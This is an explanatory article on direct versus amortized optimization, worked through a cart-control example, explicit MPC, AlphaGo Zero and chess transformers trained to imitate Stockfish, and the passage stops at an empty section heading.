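# Amortized and direct optimization: does an optimizer have to search at run time?

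## What is the difference between optimizing now and having been optimized?

Direct and amortized optimization are two ways for a system to arrive at a good answer. A direct optimizer works out the answer when the case arrives, by comparing candidates or solving equations to do well on some measure of quality. An amortized optimizer applies a fixed mapping from cases to answers, and the work of finding good answers was done earlier, when that mapping was built. A chess program that examines millions of positions before each move is a direct optimizer, while a neural network that takes in the board and outputs a move in one pass through its layers is usually an amortized one. The distinction comes from statistics and control engineering. Since 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have also used it to argue about what sort of optimizer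 a trained network is.

A small control problem shows both kinds of optimization. Some quantity x, such as a cart's distance from a mark on the floor, should be near zero. At each step a controller chooses a push u between −1 and 1, and x becomes x + u. The controller's task is to minimize (x + u)² + u², where the first term penalizes the remaining distance and the second penalizes effort.

Controller A solves this problem from scratch at every step. It might start from u = 0 and repeatedly shift u a little in the direction that lowers the cost. With x = 1 and a step size of 0.1, its guesses are 0, −0.2, −0.32, −0.392, −0.435 and so on, approaching −0.5. The cost at −0.5 is 0.5, compared with 1 for either doing nothing or pushing the cart all the way to the mark.

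Controller B instead looks at x and applies a rule that an engineer worked out beforehand. The engineer set the derivative of the cost to zero, 2(x + u) + 2u = 0, and got u = −x/2. That answer is outside the permitted range when x is below −2 or above 2, so the stored rule is to push −x/2 when x is between −2 and 2, and otherwise to push with full force, −1 if x is positive and +1 if x is negative.

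If A runs its adjustments to convergence, you can't distinguish it from B by recording positions and pushes. From x = 3, both push −1, then −1 again, then −0.5, moving the cart from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.5. But A uses the cost function to compute its pushes, while B doesn't contain the function at all. If the cost function changes to (x + u)² + 3u², which penalizes effort more heavily, A's push at x = 1 becomes −0.25 once someone enters the new function. B will keep pushing −0.5 until someone redoes the algebra.

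### Definitions

The *objective* is the function that scores candidate answers. A *policy* maps what a system observes to what it does. A and B therefore have the same policy but compute it differently.

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form. Write x for the context (the case in hand), y for a candidate answer and f(y; x) for the objective. The best answer is then

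y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x),

which means the y that gives f its lowest value for this particular x. Each x poses its own optimization problem. Direct optimization is computing y*(x), exactly or roughly, once x has arrived. In the cart example y is the push u. Amos's own setting has continuous answers without limits on them, but a limit on u, or a finite list of legal moves, only changes the set of candidates.

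Amortized optimization replaces solving with a model ŷ_θ(x), a function with adjustable parameters θ that is typically a neural network. Training sets θ so that the output comes close to y*(x) over a probability distribution p(x) of contexts. Amos includes p(x) in the definition, alongside the objective and the model. The distribution matters because the fit is an average weighted by p(x), so a case that p(x) almost never produces has almost no influence on θ. Conditions that the training data or the design cases did not cover are *off-distribution*. No value of x is off-distribution for Controller B, since the algebra covered them all. But fitting a model only to examples with x between −2 and 2 could reasonably produce the straight line −x/2, which at x = 3 gives −1.5, a push outside the permitted range.

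When the model is a neural network, applying it takes a *forward pass*, one run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. This takes the same amount of computation for easy and hard cases. *Run-time search* means generating and evaluating several candidates after the input arrives and before giving the output. In run-time search, more computation can produce a better answer. A's successive guesses are a run-time search.

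Direct optimization is slightly broader than search. A controller could write out the equation 2(x + u) + 2u = 0 for its current x and solve for u. It would be solving against the objective at the moment of decision without comparing any candidates. But its code simplifies to −x/2, which is B. In a problem this easy, solving differs little from applying a solution, and the difference grows only when no formula exists, which is usually the case. Amos recounts that control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs are often easy to solve outright. On more complex systems that need fast reactions, solving at every step becomes infeasible, and reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) turned almost entirely to learned policies.

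### Systems that do some of each

Amos divides amortized models by whether they can still consult the objective. A *fully amortized* model maps the context to a solution and does not access f; once training is over, f could be deleted. A *semi-amortized* model does access f, usually iteratively. A common version learns a starting point ŷ⁰ and then takes K steps downhill on the objective,

ŷᵗ = ŷᵗ⁻¹ − α∇f(ŷᵗ⁻¹; x),

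where ∇f is the slope of f with respect to the answer and α is the step size. In the cart problem, suppose training has supplied a rough first guess of −0.4 for x = 1. Two of A's steps take it to −0.44 and then −0.464, which is nearer to −0.5 than A got in four steps from zero.

Methods differ widely in how much of the procedure training supplies. It may supply the starting point or the whole rule for updating the guess. In RLQP, a method by Ichnowski and colleagues that Amos describes, a network picks only the step size, and a conventional solver for quadratic problems does the rest. Amos also distinguishes semi-amortization from *warm-starting*, in which engineers train a network to guess the answer and then add a solver to refine it. Semi-amortized training often includes the solver's steps, so it favours starting points from which the solver reaches a good solution, which may not be the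 ones closest to the answer.

Game-playing programs combine the two kinds of optimization on a larger scale. They can be called *hybrid systems* because learned policies or value estimates guide their run-time search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes one in detail, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Given a board position, the program's single network produces two outputs in one forward pass: a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning (the value).

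A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses them. The tree has the present position at its root and a branch for each move considered. Every branch has three numbers: the network's prior probability P for the move, a count N of how often the search has followed the branch, and the average value Q of the positions found beyond it. In each simulation, the program starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), until it reaches a position it has not yet expanded. It runs the network once on that position to get a value and priors for the moves from there, then updates N and Q along the path. In the main training run, AlphaGo Zero did 1,600 simulations for each move, in about 0.4 seconds, and chose its move according to the visit counts at the root.

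The learned policy guides the search through the bonus. Suppose two moves have equal average value and priors of 0.6 and 0.1. The search visits the likelier move first, and each visit shrinks that move's bonus. After five visits the bonuses are equal (0.6/6 and 0.1/1), and after six the search tries the other move. The policy therefore delays unlikely moves without ruling them out, and the search can still choose a move the network rated poorly if the positions after it turn out well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the learned policy as controlling the breadth of the tree and the learned value as controlling its depth, because the search can stop at a position and use the value estimate when playing to the end would take too much computation.

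A good policy can make a search much more selective. AlphaZero, the successor program that also plays chess and shogi, examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, while the conventional engine Stockfish examined 70 million. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. These counts don't measure total computation, since each of AlphaZero's evaluations is a pass through a deep network on specialized chips.

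AlphaGo Zero's search optimizes directly against a stand-in for the true objective, and that stand-in is itself amortized. The true objective in Go is winning, but the rules determine a winner only when the game ends, and most simulations stop before then. The search therefore mostly compares the network's estimates of the chance of winning. Without the search, a player that always chooses the move the network rates most probable is fully amortized. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also built this player, and they note that the search usually selects much stronger moves than the raw network does.

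### Where the term comes from

"Amortize" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time. It entered this subject through *inference*, which means working out the probabilities of hidden causes from observations. Exact inference takes a lot of computation, and standard algorithms start from scratch on each new question. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) contrasted this with human perception, since people recognize words and scenes within a few hundred milliseconds, too quickly for a long calculation. They suggested that humans and robots face many similar inference problems and can do part of the work in advance. Their algorithm learns from earlier samples how to step backwards from observations to likely causes. It then checks each proposal against the original model before accepting it, so it would count as semi-amortized in Amos's later vocabulary.

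*Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) tested the idea on people. It described the standard algorithms as "memoryless" because answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. People do not seem to work that way. For example, a blotchy photograph of a dalmatian is very hard to make out at first but instantly recognizable afterward. To test whether people also reuse earlier reasoning, the study gave 146 subjects a puzzle about a hierarchy of military officers, some of whom might defect. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior does and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. One question was part of the calculation for another, harder question, and half of the subjects saw the easier one first. In that group, subjects' answers to the easy question predicted their answers to the hard one (a correlation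 of 0.28). The group that saw the hard question first showed no significant correlation. A second experiment found that people also answered the hard question faster when the easy one had come before it.

A correlation of 0.28 is modest, and Gershman and Goodman say that their data leave open which inference algorithm people use. The experiments support only the idea that people reuse earlier computations. Gershman and Goodman had in mind a simpler kind of reuse than a trained network, in which the mind stores an intermediate result, as a program might in a cache, and uses it in later answers.

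*Variational inference* connects inference to optimization, and Amos says the term took hold there. This method replaces the exact probabilities with a simpler distribution and looks for the parameters that make it fit best. Finding them is an optimization problem of the form above, with the data point as x and the parameters as y. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, predicts those parameters in a forward pass instead of solving for them. In Amos's example with images of handwritten digits, prediction took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving the batch from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Meanwhile, researchers in control and reinforcement learning had arrived at the same technique under other names.

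The alignment discussion got the term "amortized optimization" from Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), written as part of work at the AI-safety company Conjecture. Millidge was trying to clear up a recurring dispute about whether systems trained by reward go on to optimize for reward. In his terms, a direct optimizer computes a response to each new situation on the fly, as tree search does. An amortized optimizer has learned a function from a dataset of problems and successful solutions, and it handles a new problem by generalizing from them. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the true optimum, while an amortized optimizer reaches the best estimate that its data support. If the data contain nothing like the true optimum, more computation will not supply it. Millidge draws conclusions about safety from this contrast.

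One commenter under the essay objected that its equations were written for variational inference and did not match its verbal definition, and offered a simpler pair. A direct system outputs the y that minimizes a loss L(y) over the answers it can explore. An amortized system outputs f_φ(x), where φ is the parameter setting that minimized the average loss over a dataset. This version is more useful because it shows that both kinds involve a minimization, over answers at run time for the direct system and over parameters before x arrives for the amortized one.

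Another commenter described two ways to improve a language model's answers with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. One is to generate many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. The other is to train the language model against those scores until a single attempt tends to score well. Both methods use the same reward model, but only the first needs it at run time.

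### Model-free and model-based learning

Reinforcement learning already had a similar distinction. *Model-free* methods learn a policy, or an estimate of how good each state or action is, directly from experience. *Model-based* methods use a model of how actions change the world, typically to plan. In model predictive control, a standard form of such planning, the controller finds the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over some horizon, carries out the first action, and solves again from the resulting state. Millidge treats model-free methods as closely related to amortized optimization, and model-based methods as closely related to direct optimization.

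The distinction between direct and amortized optimization only loosely matches the one between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. PILCO, an early model-based method that Amos classes as amortization, fits a model of the system's dynamics and uses it to train a policy, which then runs without any planning. Q-learning is model-free, but it can be described as either amortized or direct. It learns a function Q(x, u) that estimates the total future reward of taking action u in state x, and in its usual form it then picks the action with the highest Q. Millidge counts it as amortized because reward has no part in the system's operation after training. Amos treats finding the action with the highest Q as a separate optimization problem, which a system may either solve at each state or amortize into a policy. Both descriptions are accurate, but they take different functions as the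 objective, so "direct" and "amortized" have a settled meaning only once the objective is specified.

Defining these terms leaves three questions open. The first is whether only controller A counts as an optimizer, or whether B, which does everything A does without searching, counts too. The second is how the two kinds of controller generalize, since two that agree on every familiar case may disagree badly on an unfamiliar one. The third is where trained networks fall. Training builds a network by amortized optimization, but the resulting mapping might store answers or run its own search, within one forward pass or across several.

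## How is a search compiled into a fixed mapping, and what does it cost?

Controller B's rule exists because an engineer could solve the cart problem on paper for every x at once. Few problems can be solved in a line of algebra, but there are other ways to get a fixed mapping. An algorithm can carry out the engineer's derivation piece by piece and store an exact answer for every case, though this soon becomes impractical as problems grow. A model can handle much larger problems by learning from cases that a solver has already worked out, or from the objective alone, but its answers are only approximately right.

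### Solving every case in advance

Model predictive control (MPC) normally solves an optimization problem at every step. *Explicit* MPC solves these problems beforehand. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) presents an algorithm for doing this when the system has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and limits on actions and states. The resulting control rule is continuous and piecewise linear, which means that the possible states divide into regions, and within each region the best action is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

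The optimization problem has the form

minimize ½zᵀQz + (Fx)ᵀz subject to Gz ≤ W + Sx,

where z lists the planned actions, x is the current state, and the matrices encode the dynamics, costs and limits. The difficulty is in the limits. At the best plan some of them are *active*, meaning that the plan goes right up to them, and the rest make no difference. If you knew which ones were active, you could treat those as equations, ignore the others, and solve for z with ordinary linear algebra. The answer would come out as z = Kx + h.

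The algorithm therefore assumes a set of active limits, derives K and h, and then finds the states for which the assumption is correct. In those states, the plan must respect all the other limits, and each active limit must be holding the plan back. Both conditions are linear inequalities in x, so they define a region with flat sides. The algorithm then crosses each side into the neighbouring region, where usually one limit has become active or inactive, and repeats the process until it finds no new regions.

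The cart has two limits, u ≥ −1 and u ≤ 1, which can't both be active at once. The three remaining cases are the three pieces of Controller B's rule. The rule slopes in the middle, where neither limit is active, and applies full force on each side, where one limit is active.

Planning two steps ahead, with the same cost at each step, doubles the number of limits to four. Four limits give 16 conceivable sets of active limits, but only five regions. When x is between −5/3 and 5/3, neither push reaches a limit, and the first push is −0.6x. From 5/3 to 3, only the first push is at its limit, and beyond 3 both are. The regions for negative x mirror these. Only the first push is ever carried out, so the two outer regions on each side can be merged, leaving three regions.

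At run time the program finds the region that contains the current state and applies that region's linear rule. Bemporad (2015), in *A multiparametric quadratic programming algorithm with polyhedral computations*, calls the result a "lookup table of affine gains" and notes that it gives exactly the same outputs as solving the problem online. Finding the region usually takes most of the time. An engineer can calculate the maximum number of steps in advance, which is useful when a controller has to respond by a deadline.

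The problem is the number of regions, which can reach 2^q with q limits, one for each possible active set. Every extra step of planning adds more limits. Real counts are far below this bound because most combinations of limits are never active together. Bemporad's motor-control example has 18 limits, which allow 262,144 active sets, but his algorithm found only 215 regions, in 5.3 seconds on a laptop. Even so, he says the number of regions typically grows exponentially with the number of limits. In his tests on random problems with six parameters, going from 4 limits to 20 increased the average computing time from 0.013 to 1.29 seconds.

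This growth has kept the method to small problems with short planning horizons, according to *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020). *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case* (2025) still describes the growth as the main challenge.

One workaround is to run the online controller in simulation and store only the regions it visits most. For a state outside the stored regions, the program can use the rule of the region whose boundaries the state violates least, but the resulting action may break a limit. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) drops the regions and fits a policy to sample trajectories collected offline. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, whereas the number of regions may grow exponentially.

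### Learning from solved cases

Fitting a model to known solutions is what Amos calls regression-based learning. A solver finds y*(x) for many contexts, and training then minimizes the average squared distance

L_reg(θ) = E‖y*(x) − ŷ_θ(x)‖²,

where E is the average over the distribution p(x). When the solutions come from a slower procedure such as a search, this is *distillation*. In control and reinforcement learning, where they usually come from an expert's recorded behaviour, it goes by the name of behavioural cloning.

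Suppose someone who doesn't know Controller B's formula runs Controller A at positions spread evenly between −4 and 4, then fits a straight line u = −kx to its pushes u*(x). The least-squares value of k is the average of −x·u*(x) divided by the average of x², which is 22/64, or about 0.344. This lies between the true rule's steepness of 0.5 in the middle and zero at its flat ends.

The compromise is poor in places. At x = 2, the line gives a push of −0.69 when the best push is −1, which raises the cost from 2.00 to 2.20. At x = 4, it gives a push of −1.375, which breaks the limit. That push would have a cost of 8.78, compared with 10 for the best permitted push, so judging the policy by cost alone would make breaking the limit look like an improvement.

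Squared distance can also be a bad measure of how much an error matters. If the objective is y₁² + 100y₂², an error of 0.1 in y₁ adds 0.01 to the objective, while the same error in y₂ adds 1. Regression weights the two errors equally. Regression also works poorly when a case has several best answers. If a cart is midway between two equally good targets, pushing left and pushing right may both be optimal, but a model trained on a mixture of the two will learn to average them and leave the cart where it is.

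Amos nevertheless recommends regression for distilling known solutions into a faster model, though those solutions have to be obtained first. Training never has to evaluate the objective, which helps when each evaluation requires a slow simulation. The examples also show the model where the best answer is, even if following the slope of the objective from the model's current guess would lead to a worse one.

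### Learning from the objective alone

Objective-based learning does without the solutions. It scores the model's own answers and minimizes their average cost,

L_obj(θ) = E f(ŷ_θ(x); x).

For each context, the model makes a prediction. The training program then finds which change to the prediction would lower the loss and adjusts the model's parameters to move the prediction that way.

The cart shows how close this is to direct optimization. Controller A's first step at x = 1 moved its push from 0 to −0.2. Suppose we train the policy u = −kx on the same case with the same step size, starting from k = 0. The first update raises k to 0.2, so the policy also pushes −0.2 at x = 1. But because all cases share k, the update also changes the policy's push at other values of x, for example to −0.4 at x = 2. Controller A's step helps only with the current case. Amos notes more generally that if there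 is only one context and the parameters are the answer itself, objective-based training is ordinary gradient descent on that answer.

If nothing enforces the limit, this training gives k = 0.5 instead of regression's 0.344. That value is exactly right for x between −2 and 2, but at x = 4 the policy pushes −2, which exceeds the limit. One way to enforce the limit is to pass the output through a function that forces it into the permitted range. Cutting off the policy's pushes at −1 and 1 turns it into Controller B, without solving any individual cases.

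In *Meta Optimal Transport*, Amos, Luise and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to a harder problem. Optimal transport is the problem of finding the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution of mass into another, such as moving the ink in one image to form a second. They trained a network on the objective alone to predict a solution, which a standard solver then refined. On problems involving data on a sphere, the solver took 0.88 seconds from its usual starting point and 0.078 seconds from the network's prediction. On images of handwritten digits, the time fell only from 4.5 to 2.3 milliseconds, because those problems were already quick to solve.

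Objective-based learning handles ties better than regression because it only has to find one good answer. However, it can get stuck at an answer that small changes don't improve, and the version described so far needs the slope of the objective, which isn't available in many reinforcement learning problems. For example, a robot can try an action and observe the reward, but it can't observe the derivative of the reward with respect to the action.

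*Policy gradient* methods get around this by having the policy output probabilities over actions. The system samples an action u in state x, observes the reward R, and changes the parameters in proportion to

(R − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(u | x),

where π_θ(u | x) is the probability the policy gave to that action and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. If the action did better than the baseline, the update makes it more likely, and if it did worse, less likely. Averaged over many samples, these updates move the policy towards higher expected reward. The price is noise, since each trial gives information only about the action the system happened to take.

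Training takes more compute and memory when the model contains a solver, as the semi-amortized models in the previous section do. The training program has to store every intermediate step and work backward through all of them to find how an early guess affected the final answer, and this process often becomes unstable. Amos reports that most such methods therefore train through only tens of steps, while solving the same problems from scratch may take 100,000 steps or more than a million.

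### When the policy improves its own teacher

Regression requires good answers as training targets, and no solver can supply perfect ones for games like Go. *Expert iteration* gets good answers from a search that the policy guides. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method under this name, and AlphaGo Zero trains in much the same way.

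The program starts with an untrained network and plays games against itself, running a tree search before every move. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network learns to copy it. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 but 75% of the search's visits go to that move, training pushes the network's probability towards 0.75. Training also adjusts the network's value estimate to predict who won the game. The next round of games uses the updated network, so the search spends less time on bad moves and evaluates positions more accurately.

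Ordinary distillation, such as training a network to copy a chess engine, has a fixed teacher. In expert iteration, the teacher improves along with the student, so after enough rounds the network may play better without search than the first round's search did. The network and the search can keep improving as long as the search finds moves that the network underrates. If the search consistently misjudges some type of position, the network will learn the same mistake.

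### The amortization gap

The *amortization gap* is the loss in quality from using the mapping's answer instead of the best available answer for the same case:

gap(x) = f(ŷ_θ(x); x) − f(y*(x); x).

For the straight-line policy at x = 2, the amortization gap is 2.20 − 2.00 = 0.20. The term comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018), which separates two kinds of error. If a variational autoencoder uses bell curves and the true probabilities have a more complicated shape, even the best bell curve for an image will be somewhat wrong. This loss is the *approximation gap*. The amortization gap is the further loss when the network predicts a bell curve that isn't the best one.

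A direct optimizer has the approximation gap too. If the cart's motor had only three settings, −1, 0 and 1, the lowest cost it could achieve at x = 1 would be 1, compared with 0.5 for a motor that can push −0.5, and no amount of searching would remove the difference. The loss from restricting the policy to a straight line belongs to the amortization gap, because the restriction limits the mapping, not the set of answers. At x = 2, the motor can produce the right push, but the policy doesn't output it.

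Cremer, Li and Duvenaud found that the errors they measured often came more from imperfect prediction networks than from overly simple distributions. In those cases, a better network or a few steps of direct optimization might reduce the error, while more flexible distributions would not help much.

A policy with a small average gap can still have larger gaps at some positions. If the motor limits the straight-line policy's pushes to between −1 and 1, the average gap over positions from −4 to 4 is about 0.07, on an average optimal cost of 3. But the gap is zero at x = 0 and x = 4, and rises to about 0.22 near x = 2.2, just past the bend in the true rule. More data wouldn't fix this, since 0.344 is already the best slope by least squares. Measuring the gap requires knowing the best answer, which nobody knows in Go. A search there can show that a network's move was worse than some alternative,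 but not how far it was from perfect play.

### When compiling pays off

If training costs T, and answering one query costs c_direct by solving and c_amortized by applying the mapping, then amortizing saves computation once the number of queries N satisfies

N > T / (c_direct − c_amortized).

For the image model in the previous section, predicting a batch of 1,024 answers takes 0.4 milliseconds, which saves nearly all of the 8 seconds needed to solve for them. If training the predictor took an hour, it would save that much time after 450 batches, or about 460,000 images. Training a variational autoencoder can require many more batches than that, because the problems have to be solved again at every step as the rest of the network changes. A million batches would take about 93 days to solve and under seven minutes to predict.

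The optimal transport results show how much the break-even point depends on the solver's speed. Amos and colleagues report that all their experiments took a few hours on a single graphics processor. If training took three hours for each type of problem, the network would break even after about 13,500 problems on the sphere, where it saves 0.8 seconds per problem, but only after about 4.9 million on the digit images, where it saves 2.2 milliseconds. They point out that the method doesn't help someone who doesn't need to solve such problems repeatedly.

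For regression, T includes the work of solving the training cases. A model trained on 100,000 solved cases can't save work overall until it has answered more than 100,000 new ones, unless someone needed those solutions anyway. Changing the objective can also mean repeating the work in T, as it did for Controller B when the penalty on effort increased.

The rule considers only computation, but response time and answer quality can matter more. A controller that must respond within a millisecond may need a fixed mapping even if it will never answer enough queries to save as much computation as training used. The amortization gap affects every query, so if the average loss from worse answers outweighs the computation saved per query, amortizing is never worthwhile, however large N becomes.

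### Exchanging training for search

Hybrid systems can divide their computation between training and run time. Jones measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using agents modelled on AlphaZero that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He varied how much computation the agents used for training and for search during play. At a given level of play, a tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in search computation. This tradeoff held until the search was down to a single position.

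Whether this rate favours training depends on how many moves are played, because training and a single move start from different amounts of computation. Suppose training takes T units of computation and each move takes c. Increasing training to 10T adds 9T and reduces the computation per move to c/15. By the break-even rule, this lowers the total after about 9.6 × T/c moves. Another tenfold increase adds 90T but saves only the difference between c/15 and c/225 on each move, so it needs about 1,450 × T/c moves. At Jones's rate, each further tenfold increase in training needs 150 times as many moves to break even as the one before.

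A system that will play relatively few games should therefore keep much of its search, while it is worth compiling much more of the search in a system that will answer an enormous number of queries. Jones's rate comes from small Hex boards and one family of agents, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in other domains. His agents could also still search when they needed to.

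## How close does a network without search come to the search it copies?

You can measure how much a compiled search loses by training a network to copy a strong search and then having the two play each other. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) did this for chess. Its networks were transformers, the type behind most language models, with up to 270 million parameters. They learned to copy Stockfish 16, a later version of the conventional engine that AlphaZero played.

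The training positions came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and produced a score. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains about 15.3 billion *action values*, each an estimate of the chance of winning after a given move in a given position. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken 8,864 days to calculate them.

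Stockfish normally gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of c centipawns to a winning chance with the formula

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 c)),

so a lead of one pawn becomes 59% and a lead of ten pawns becomes 97.5%. They then divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin.

### Three things to copy

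A network can learn three different things from these labels, and each leads to a different policy.

An action-value network takes a position and a move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. The program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times per turn on average, and plays the move with the highest prediction. A state-value network takes only a position. The program tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest chance of winning. A behavioural cloning network learns to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly, so it needs only one forward pass per move.

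Behavioural cloning is the only one of the three policies that learns the whole decision in training. The other two learn to score moves and compare the scores at run time. Whether picking the best of 30 scored moves counts as search depends on the definition of search. None of the three policies explicitly looks beyond the next move.

In a test with small networks trained on the same games, the action-value policy was rated 492 points above behavioural cloning, and the state-value policy 257 points above it. Much of the gap between the first two policies came from the amount of data, since each position supplies about 30 action values but only one state value. When all three networks trained on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value policies were about equal, and both were still about 250 points above behavioural cloning. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning does worse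 because its labels show which move Stockfish preferred but not by how much. A position with two nearly equal moves gets the same kind of label as one where every move but one loses.

### Playing strength with and without search

The main experiment used action values. In a tournament among chess programs, the largest network reached an Elo rating of 2299 and its teacher reached 2711. By the standard Elo formula, this 412-point gap means that the network would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against its teacher, counting a draw as half a point.

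The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Each played in three ways: choosing the move its policy rated highest, choosing the move with the best value estimate, and running a tree search with 400 simulations.

| Program | Policy alone | Values of next positions | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
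| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These results isolate the effect of search better than the comparison with Stockfish does, because each row uses a single network. Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Comparing the two programs is less informative, because they differ in training method and in how much of the game's history they receive.

The 412-point gap also understates how far the network is behind Stockfish's normal search. As the teacher, Stockfish had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including the obviously bad ones. This inefficient search took about 1.5 seconds per position. When Stockfish could divide 1.5 seconds among the moves as it normally does, its rating rose to 2935, which is 636 points above the network's.

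The network was much faster than its teacher, averaging 57 milliseconds per move in a separate timing test. But Leela with search took only 116 milliseconds, and its tournament rating was 559 points higher than the network's. Removing the search doesn't guarantee the best play for a given amount of time, especially when the network is large and has to run once for every legal move.

On chess puzzles, the network came much closer to the searching programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for its teacher and 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Yet AlphaZero with search was 171 points stronger in the tournament. One reason may be that a full game gives a player many more chances to go wrong. A player who makes a serious mistake on 1% of moves has a 33% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. Strong human players who reviewed the network's games found that, in most of its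 losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder could explain the result.

### The rating against humans

On Lichess, the same network earned a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz, a fast form of chess. That is in the range of grandmasters, the highest class of human player. Against programs, it earned only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Humans often resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network time to make a mistake. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also exploit the network's tactical errors more reliably.

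The network's rating against humans rests on 174 fast games, which suit the network because more time to think would help a human opponent but not the network. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because nobody has evaluated them at classical time controls, which give players much longer. The only other games against a person that they cite are five played by a newer Leela network. It won all five without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), but its opponent was rated only a little above 2100.

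### Could the network have memorized the answers?

Chess has far too many positions for the training data to cover, but popular openings recur often. In a test set of ordinary games from a different month, 14.7% of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from very early in the game. Among the puzzles, the figure was 1.33%. Even if the network solved all of those from memory, it must have solved about 95.3% of the puzzles whose starting positions it had not seen.

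The network's strength is unlikely to come from memorizing openings. The researchers normally removed duplicate positions from the training data, so the network saw a common opening position no more often than a rare one. When they restored the natural frequencies, a small network got much more practice on common positions, but its puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

These results show that the network doesn't rely mainly on retrieving stored positions, but they don't show what it does instead. The test positions also came from ordinary chess, and chess variants are a harder test of generalization.

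More parameters helped, though with diminishing returns. The networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters had tournament ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. The last increase, which doubled the layers from 8 to 16, added only 40 points.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the depth of small networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A search repeats similar steps many times, and a network might learn to carry out some of those steps in successive layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helped up to a point, but it could help without any internal search. Only studies of a network's internals, such as those of Leela, can show whether the network searches.

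Giving Stockfish ten times as long to label each move barely changed a small network's puzzle accuracy, which was 83.3% instead of 84.0%. A network of that size was evidently limited by how well it could learn from the labels rather than by their quality. The researchers leave open whether much larger networks would match Stockfish.

### Failing to finish a won game

In one game, the 9-million-parameter network had two knight checks available, one forcing checkmate in three moves and the other in five, and it played the slower one. Either check wins if the moves after it are correct, but the networks sometimes played aimlessly in completely won positions until they drew or even lost.

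The problem begins with the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and the researchers recorded all of these as a 100% chance of winning. The highest bin starts at about 99.2%, or a lead of roughly 13 pawns. A mate in three, a mate in five and an enormous lead with no immediate mate can therefore all have the same label, and the network's choice between them then depends on small prediction errors.

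The network also has no record of its earlier moves. It might begin one winning plan, switch to a second, then return to the first. Each move preserves the win, but the game gets no closer to ending, and every extra move is another chance to blunder. Copying Stockfish's preferred move wouldn't solve this, because the researchers derived that move from the same scores and broke ties arbitrarily.

A run-time search can carry out a forced mate without remembering a plan. If the program finds a mate in three and plays the first move, its next search can find the remaining mate in two. Because the program ranks faster mates higher, it keeps choosing the line it has already started.

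A network without search could also learn to prefer faster mates if it had better labels. Suppose the label for a mate in k moves were 100 × 0.99^k. A mate in three would then get 97.0% and a mate in five 95.1%, which fall in different bins. Positions without a forced mate would need lower labels than any position with one. If the network predicted these labels accurately, choosing the move with the highest prediction each turn would lead it steadily towards checkmate.

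*On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) describes a related signal that Leela's developers added to their networks, an extra output called the "moves left head" that predicts how much longer the game will last. Leela's policy can also learn to finish games by copying the moves of a search. In an endgame that Miłosz and colleagues analyse, only one of 24 legal moves gives immediate checkmate. A recent Leela policy assigns a probability of 68.7% to that move and 26.6% to a check that doesn't end the game, so a player that always takes the top choice wins at once. Miłosz and colleagues report that this network is already good at converting won positions.

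A network can therefore stay with a plan without looking ahead at run time, but only if its training signal distinguishes progress from merely keeping a winning position. For the games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues used a simpler remedy. If the network gave its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish preferred. The program therefore earned its Lichess ratings with some help from search in finishing won games.

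### How large the gap is now

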